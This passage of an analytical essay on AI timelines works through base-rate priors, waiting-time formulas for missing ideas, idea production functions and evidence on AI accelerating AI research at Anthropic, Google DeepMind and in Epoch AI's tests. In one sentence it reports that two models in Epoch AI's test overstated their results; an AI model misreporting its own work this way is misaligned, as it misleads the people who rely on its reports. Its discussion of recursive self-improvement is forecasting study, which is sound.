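He also tried measuring attempts by effort instead of calendar years, counting each 1 per cent increase in total AI research, or in the size of the largest training run, as one attempt. Both have grown quickly, so this gives many more attempts by 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8 per cent using research and 15 per cent using training runs. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18.

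By design, the method takes no account of how well AI works, and this has become harder to defend. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year version counts 70 failures with 10 years left, so the probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. Six of those failures are the years in which language models learned to write software and prove theorems. Davidson warned in 2021 that the method's near-term probabilities were too high because the best systems were so far from AGI, but today's systems give much less reason to lower them.

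A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 2022 Epoch AI explainer, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a way to spread probability over a long period. If a forecaster fixes the chance of success over the first 20 years, for example, year-long and month-long trials give almost the same result. But the forecaster still has to choose that 20-year chance, and Davidson's own range for the starting chance runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

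### Waiting for one idea or for several

If ideas arrive at random at an average rate of r a year and k of them are missing, the wait has a mean of k/r years. The chance that all k arrive within t years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-rt} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(rt)^i}{i!}$$

The sum covers the ways to fall short, from no ideas at all to k − 1. For a rate of one idea every five years (r = 0.2), the results are:

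| Missing ideas | Mean wait | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 18% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 10 years | 1.8% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 15 years | 0.1% | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 25 years | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |

Three missing ideas take three times as long as one on average, but are about 160 times less likely to all arrive within a year. Someone who thinks one, three and five missing ideas are equally likely should give a 6 per cent chance of success in the next year, and more than 99 per cent of that chance comes from the case where only one is missing. So people who disagree about the next year or two mostly disagree about whether only one idea is missing.

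The Median Group's model takes the rate as known and the number of missing ideas as unknown, while Davidson's basic rule treats AGI as a single success with an unknown rate. If we knew that ideas arrived once every five years on average, the expected wait for one idea would still be five years after ten years without it. Failure changes the forecast in Davidson's rule only because it suggests that the rate is lower than we thought.

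Davidson also tested versions in which AGI needs several breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25 per cent, and the probability by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent with one breakthrough to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. It rose because requiring many breakthroughs makes early success very unlikely, so more of the fixed 25 per cent falls in later decades. The table above seems to show the opposite because it fixes the number of ideas still missing. Davidson assumes only that at least one is missing, and most of the hundred breakthroughs may already have been made.

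### Where the rate and the number would come from

The illustrative rate of 0.2 a year is close to what one might estimate from recent AI history. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years, or 0.21 a year: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. But three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.63 a year, which puts the mean wait for another breakthrough anywhere between about 19 months and 23 years. Starting the count with a breakthrough also biases the rate upwards, and leaving out AlexNet lowers it to 0.14. Large language models are mostly scaled-up transformers, so someone separating ideas from scale might not count them at all.

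The number of missing ideas, k, is even harder to estimate, because people can list the abilities AI lacks but not the ideas that would supply them. Davidson gives one possible list of prerequisites for AGI: good exploration, hierarchical planning, memory, and learning from few examples. One new training method might provide all of them, or learning from few examples might alone take five separate discoveries. Sutskever thinks current methods lack something important, but a forecaster can't infer from that whether k should be 1 or 5.

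Even a correct count would not be enough, because the wait also depends on how the ideas relate to each other. The formula assumes that the field as a whole finds one idea every five years, however many are missing. Suppose instead that three teams work in parallel, each on one of three necessary ideas, and each at a rate of 0.2 a year. The mean wait for all three falls from 15 years to about 9, and the chance of finding them all within a year rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. If the three ideas are instead rival routes to the same ability, so that any one of them is enough, the chance within a year is 45 per cent. A forecaster who knew only that researchers were pursuing three ideas could not tell which of these figures applied.

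The rate will also change as research labour and computing power grow, and as AI takes over more of the research. If the rate rises from 0.2 to 1 idea a year, the chance that three missing ideas arrive within a year goes from 0.1 to 8 per cent.

### Breakthroughs that narrow later research

More researchers may not find new ideas faster if they all look in the same place. Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of crowding in 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. For each year, they measured how unequally the papers' main keywords were distributed, using a Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean extreme concentration. The coefficient barely changed until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent. Of 919,000 moves by researchers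 between subfields, 54 per cent were into AI.

Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the papers' titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea becomes active when it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and stops being active after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. Each breakthrough also raised the ceiling towards which the number of active ideas grew. The number then dropped below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They conclude that a big breakthrough draws so many people to one approach that it uses up the variety of ideas that would have produced the next one.

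If they are right, the rate in the waiting-time formula is not constant. Ideas that extend a breakthrough would come quickly in the years after it, while ideas that could replace it would become less likely. A forecaster who measured the rate during a boom would expect the next replacement too soon.

There is strong evidence that attention has narrowed, but only weak evidence that this delays breakthroughs. New nouns are a poor measure of new methods. "Attention" and "transformer" were old words in 2017, although Lu and colleagues got similar results using phrases instead of single nouns. A word counts as new only if it has never met the standard before, so the share of new words should tend to fall as the vocabulary grows. The data contain only two completed cycles since 2012, and the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion. The wait between breakthroughs has not grown either.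 By the study's dating, about five years passed between AlexNet and the transformer, and another five between the transformer and the rise of large language models. Published papers also leave out whatever companies such as Sutskever's keep secret.

Lu and colleagues don't claim they can predict the next breakthrough. They think its seeds are "almost certainly already in the field", but they write that neither publication data nor peer reviews reliably identify the work that will start it.

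### Mathematics as a test of human base rates

Davidson's best data came from Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. Bergal took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. She estimated the share still open after a given time, using a method from medical statistics that accounts for conjectures not yet resolved. The results closely fit a constant chance of resolution of about 0.6 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of 117 years. The sample is biased because people remember some conjectures for being hard and some old ones only because someone solved them. Bergal suggested that these times could inform forecasts about open problems in AI to the extent that the two kinds of problem are alike.

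AI solved mathematical problems at a very different rate in 2026. In February, one of OpenAI's models probably solved at least five of ten unpublished research problems, according to the company's *First Proof submissions* (2026). By the start of August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI's next release, in October, included that information. The company posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems and withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports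 that the model was given about 4,000 problems.

That is a result on about 9 per cent of the problems. At Bergal's rate, human mathematicians would need roughly 16 years to resolve that share of a list of conjectures. The comparison is rough because the 372 results include partial progress and the two sets of problems were chosen differently. But even if only a quarter of the results were full solutions of comparable difficulty, the release would match about four years of human work on the whole list.

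Forecasts by people who knew the field did poorly too. Live Science described AI as "still some distance" from solving the Navier–Stokes prize problem before OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, GPT 5.6 Pro has since solved, on its first attempt, two problems that Gowers had spent considerable time on.

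A base rate drawn from human research therefore depends on the researchers as much as on the problems, and it can become obsolete within a year. This has little direct effect on Davidson's figure, because he considered mathematical conjectures his least informative comparison. But his other comparisons also record how quickly people made discoveries without AI, so the same objection applies to them.

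Part of the burst in 2026 may be temporary. After OpenAI announced the ten August results, people found that other models could solve some of the same problems, even through an ordinary chat window. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls this a "mathematical proofs overhang", in which the main obstacle was often that nobody had asked a model to try. The first models to work through a backlog will solve the problems already within reach, so their success rate overstates how well they would do on the rest.

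A missing idea in AI is also harder to find than a proof of an open conjecture, partly because a conjecture is a precise statement that somebody has already written down. According to Physics World, posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them, and some solutions require new tools, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture from a box and trying to prove it. AI research has even fewer ready-made problems. For example, nobody has turned Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly into a statement that someone could prove or refute.

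Checking an answer also takes much less computing power in mathematics than in AI research. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof without running an experiment, so a company can try thousands of problems at once and discard the failures. A new training method has to work in a real training run, and if its benefit depends on scale, the results of a small run may be misleading. Progress in mathematics is therefore a better guide to how quickly AI will find improvements that show up in small tests than to how quickly it will find an advance like the transformer.

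AI may still help with larger ideas by searching old work. Scientific American reports that most of AI's early help with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was a powerful form of literature search, though in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. If Lu and colleagues are right that the beginnings of the next breakthrough are already in the field, a system that can read the whole literature could find a neglected method long before researchers working on transformers would return to it. Someone would still have to pay for a training run to test the method.

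## How do researchers, computing power and AI itself turn into new ideas?

A count of past discoveries gives a rate for new ideas but doesn't explain what sets it. Economists who study growth use an *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research labour, experiments and the ideas already found. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995. In simple notation it is

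$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{a}A^{1-b}$$

Here A is the level of methods, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, measures A by the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so A doubles when that compute halves. The exponent a determines how much extra research helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes methods improve about 1.6 times as fast.

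The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods:

$$g = c\,\frac{R^{a}}{A^{b}}$$

If b is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent. To keep the growth rate constant, research effort has to grow b/a times as fast as A.

### Moore's law and the return to research

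Between 1971 and 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research at the end of the period as at the beginning. The number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years, so each doubling took on average about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

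The *return to research* is the ratio a/b. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. For chips it is log(3 million)/log(18), or about 5. Cunningham and his co-authors make a similar estimate for AI by comparing the threefold annual improvement in methods that Ho and colleagues measured with roughly threefold annual growth in researchers and in experimental compute. That gives a return of 1, so research effort has to double for each doubling of A.

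Some of the extra effort came from hiring. The paper cites estimates that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would employ 243,000 after five years, so progress will slow unless something other than people does more of the research.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems replace human researchers completely, and better methods let a company run proportionally more of them on the same chips. R then grows in step with A. Writing R = kA, where k is another constant, gives

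$$g = c\,k^{a}A^{a-b}$$

If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, without any new people or chips. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. If b is greater than a, each improvement adds more to the difficulty of further progress than it adds to the AI researchers' abilities, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, that is 0.87, so each doubling comes about 13 per cent quicker. With b = 1 it is 1.23, so each takes about 23 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

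| | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| a = b | 6 months | 5 years |
| a = 0.7, b = 1 | 39 months | 15 years |

In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. No real system could do that, because physics and mathematics limit how efficient methods can become. But the row shows how a modest difference in an exponent can determine whether progress explodes or goes through a long slowdown.

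Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in 2014 that self-improving AI would improve slowly. In *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he supposed that building a mind twice as intelligent is much more than twice as hard. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence (a = 1 and b = 2 in the equation above), each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten doublings take more than 500 years. Naam also pointed out that Intel already used its own chips to design better ones. In his view, its thousands of engineers and their computers formed a kind of self-improving superintelligence, which produced Moore's law without runaway acceleration.

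The Intel example is weaker than it looks because faster chips didn't replace engineers, so the company had to hire more people to get more research. With a return to research of 5, chips that could have replaced engineers in proportion to their transistor count would have made progress accelerate very rapidly. Naam's assumption about difficulty is harder to dismiss. A square law gives a return of 0.5, and the estimate for AI is 1, exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. A twofold error in either direction would therefore change the forecast, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that.

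### Experiments as a second input

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train models to find out whether it works. According to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive but the company has no more chips for experiments, progress will speed up by less than ten times.

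When labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, the rise in research output depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a company can make up for missing chips with more labour, for example by working out in advance which experiments will fail. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other. The table shows how much research output rises under four assumptions, with labour and compute starting at equal weight.

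| Relationship | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (arithmetic mean) | 5.5 | 500 |
| Intermediate (geometric mean) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Complements (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fixed proportions (the smaller of the two) | 1 | 1 |

The intermediate case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, is popular because it keeps the mathematics simple. If labour has weight s and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates only if s × a is greater than b. With a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, s × a is 0.35, so each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the last. In the earlier example, which left out experiments, each doubling took 13 per cent less time.

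Nobody has good evidence about which row of the table applies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 by looking at how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to grow with the models they inform. If the value of many ideas depends on scale, small tests are misleading, and a fixed stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments every year. The paper suggests that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

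### How much compute past ideas required

Many valuable pretraining ideas seem to have needed little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 ideas used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all the comparison runs. That is about 22 hours on one modern chip, or $44 at the illustrative price used earlier.

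Nine of the 36 ideas took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of the nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it still learned as well. But some of the nine needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across machines, took few operations but used hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

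Barnett then asked how many of the ideas could have been developed under a legal limit on compute. About half could have been, even if the limit were the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. This suggests that a shortage of chips would not have stopped people from having ideas.

But among ideas that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of compute fell. If that growth continued to 2028, the median idea in this group would use about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million at the same illustrative price. The growth could mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, but it could equally mean that researchers run larger experiments because they have larger budgets.

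The study also counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea. It leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research behind the idea, and most of the later work showing that it held up at scale. The transformer's $44 paid for a promising result in machine translation, and other people spent far more to learn what the architecture could do. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, and those may have cost more to develop than the published ones.

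### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the opposite view to the one Barnett's figures suggest. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to new methods and that labour, whether human or AI, is never the constraint. In the long run, A then grows at a/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. A slowdown in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of methods.

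Compute and METR's time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and his co-authors derive from this, and from their assumptions, that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If agents can do two-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every seven months, they will reach tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, after 6.4 doublings, or 3.7 years. If compute grows at half the rate, the horizon will double every 14 months and the same milestone will take 7.4 years.

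A more realistic case uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In that case, agents reach month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the growth they need happens after the slowdown begins.

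The researchers checked one implication of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes language models of several sizes built with the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute along nearly the same line in both families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this decisive. The test held methods fixed, so it can't show whether researchers could keep improving them with less compute.

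The assumption about labour matters most. As the paper acknowledges, it rules out by construction any acceleration from AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips. Since the paper's data ended, time horizons have begun to double about twice as fast. This fits the model only if research compute growth sped up by a similar factor, or if reinforcement learning changed how much progress a given amount of compute produces.

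### Compute, labour and judgement in one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, combines these inputs in a single simulation. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), human programmers and AI agents build experiments, which run on a limited supply of compute. The amount learned from each experiment depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. These lessons make the software more efficient, with diminishing returns. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste.

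The same equations cover three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The December 2025 version sets the effective compute this requires by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The second stage ends when AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher, so that people no longer contribute to the work. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

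Coding matters less as the simulation goes on, because a project that can write any experiment instantly still has to wait for chips to run it. Research taste matters more, because better choices get more out of the same chips. The modellers therefore ask what would happen if only taste improved after full automation. With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last, close to the example above with b = 1. But the modellers are very unsure of the settings, and in 38 per cent of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last.

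With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to 2085. He gave a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

Changes to the model's structure affected these forecasts more than changes to the data. The group's previous model, from April 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years earlier than the new one. About two years of the difference came from giving AI assistance a smaller effect before full automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from including experimental compute, which the old model had also omitted. Events then moved the forecast earlier again, and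 by the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In the model, software improves smoothly, and no separate term represents a missing breakthrough. Kokotajlo considered adding an annual chance that a new paradigm would change the slope. He thinks the most plausible gaps in current AI are in learning continuously from experience and learning from little data, which is close to Sutskever's complaint. But he doubts that AI research needs either ability. He argues that enlarged versions of current systems might automate nearly all of it, and that the new paradigms would follow soon afterwards.

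Kokotajlo and Sutskever can therefore agree that something is missing and still give very different dates. If present methods can produce an AI that is good at research, that AI can find the missing idea. But if good research judgement itself depends on human-like learning, people have to find the idea first, and faster coding helps only to the extent that writing code was slowing them down.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

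Cunningham and his co-authors turned the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration into something a company could measure. It multiplies the return to research by two further quantities: how much better methods raise capability, and how much higher capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, on which a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has added about 6.5 points. If each additional point raises research effort by a proportion x, the condition is

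$$1 \times 6.5 \times x > 1$$

so x has to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that each additional ECI point made researchers 9 per cent more productive. They used a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which its technical staff said AI made them about four times as productive. They assumed that AI had given no benefit in February 2025, and spread the fourfold gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They expect the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop probably fell well short of the threshold in that period. They also expect the effect per point to be rising.

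The result depends heavily on the return to research. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in 2026, instead of threefold, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would already exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but no company has published how much of its research budget goes to such agents.

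### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from the eleven weeks METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

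The range widens to between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR analyses the benchmarks in other ways, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence may have disagreed about it, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

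If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Effective compute grows partly because training runs get larger, which AI researchers don't directly change. If training compute and better methods had each supplied half of the old growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. In the intermediate case, where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery on the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

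The agreement between ten and twelve is suggestive, but neither number is reliable, because the first comes from a chain of assumptions and the second from people's impressions of their own productivity. Even if the staff reports are accurate, they don't show whether the loop sustains itself. The reported speedup rose from fourfold to twelvefold between June and November, while the best ECI score gained roughly 12 points, which is again about 9 per cent per point.

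Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects more specifically that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling the pace of progress with the same compute takes 7.4 times as much labour, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Allowing for such purchases brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

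METR's finding that training compute did not cause the speed-up doesn't rule out compute for experiments as the cause, because experiments draw on a separate budget. AI could still deserve the credit if its help made the extra chips worth buying, but a forecast depends on how the speed-up happened. An acceleration from AI labour alone could continue on the chips a company already has, while one that needs matching growth in research compute will slow when growth in the chip supply slows.

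Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

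METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, with AI building its own successors, could be less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from a single doubling in pace. Under the equation, AI help can raise the growth rate once, and the boost can then fade as ideas get harder to find. Cotra points out that sustaining the higher rate for a year implies that AI's help kept growing. But further acceleration would require that help to grow even faster.

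### Different results at Google and in Epoch AI's test

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation.

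A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Things may have changed quickly, or he may have meant something looser than a measurable change in the trend. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a capability index and counts of code changes, although Google chose both measures. It also fits the case where labour and compute are complements, so saving a lot of coding time barely changes the overall rate.

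Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to improve on an existing training method and compared their results with a recent human invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain, respectively. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

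This result covers only one task and doesn't contradict METR's estimate. A laboratory's progress comes mostly from many people making many improvements, and AI can speed that up by writing code, running experiments and finding faults, without inventing a training method by itself. AI judgement also seems to have improved on smaller choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for 2025 models.

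If AI helps with some kinds of improvement much more than others, progress may come in what the paper calls *growth spurts*. Suppose a training process has two costs of equal size, and AI learns to reduce only one of them. If it makes that part a thousand times cheaper, the whole process becomes just under twice as efficient:

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1000} \approx 2.0$$

Progress is rapid while AI works on the first cost and stops when only the second remains. The paper predicts that AI will help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a program run faster on a chip, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Some of the improvements that are easy to check are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

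Cunningham and his co-authors think AI might therefore improve faster on measurable tasks while remaining weaker at making major breakthroughs, including methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also describe how progress on measurable tasks could lead to such a breakthrough. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might find a method for learning from far less data, which would be useful well beyond the benchmark.

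## How much wider should forecasts be when a few large ideas matter?

Nobody knows how strongly AI will speed up its own development, so a forecaster has to give a range of dates. The range should be at least as wide as the usual error in forecasts based on technology trends, which economists have measured, and wider still if most progress comes from a few large ideas.

### The error of an ordinary trend

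In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a bad year leaves costs 10 per cent above the old trend line, the next forecast starts from that higher level instead of returning to the line.

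To forecast t years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and each year of them adds s² to the variance, where s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, and the effect of any mistake grows in proportion to t. Together these give

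$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1s after one year, 3.2s after five and 10s after twenty. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7s. When the number of years ahead (t) is larger than the number of past changes (m), uncertainty about the slope adds more to the error than future shocks do.

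Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and neoprene. From each past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the five preceding changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks persist, so a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they added one parameter for this persistence, the predicted range of errors matched the real one well. Beyond about 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

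The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. In 2013 the trend implied that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year. The corrected model gave a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, while the simple formula gives about 1 per cent.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose the persistence parameter, 0.63, to match the errors they were trying to explain. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, which would have made the ranges too narrow. They also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because those had not clearly improved over their whole record. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A real forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will stop improving. Still, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) supports the general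 approach. For wind turbines, it found no significant difference between its random-walk forecasts and those of an ideal model, although the forecast costs tended to be too high.

Forecasts from compute more closely resemble those tested on 51 products in a 2017 paper by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* predicted costs from cumulative production and compared the results with predictions from the date alone. The two methods did about equally well because production of most goods had grown exponentially at a steady rate, so knowing production added little to knowing the date. For the same reason, forecasts from training compute and from release dates will tend to agree as long as compute grows steadily, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The paper also shows that the effect of production is easier to estimate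 when its growth is uneven. The steady growth of AI compute therefore makes it harder to predict what would happen if that growth slowed.

### Progress in jumps

A random walk with normal shocks spreads good and bad luck fairly evenly over the years. To represent ideas more directly, suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and each one raises effective compute by J orders of magnitude (J = 1 is a tenfold gain). After t years, the total gain has

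$$\text{mean} = rtJ \qquad \text{variance} = rtJ^2$$

If ideas become half as frequent and twice as large, the average pace stays the same but the variance doubles. The table compares two cases that both average one order of magnitude a year.

| | Many small ideas | Few large ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 10 a year | 1 every five years |
| Gain from each idea | 0.1 (a factor of 1.26) | 5 (a factor of 100,000) |
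| Average gain over five years | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation over five years | 0.7 | 5 |
| Chance of no gain in five years | Almost zero | 37% |
| Chance of gaining 5 or more in the first year | Almost zero | 18% |
| Time to gain 5, from the 10% to the 90% point | 4.1 to 5.9 years | 0.5 to 11.5 years |

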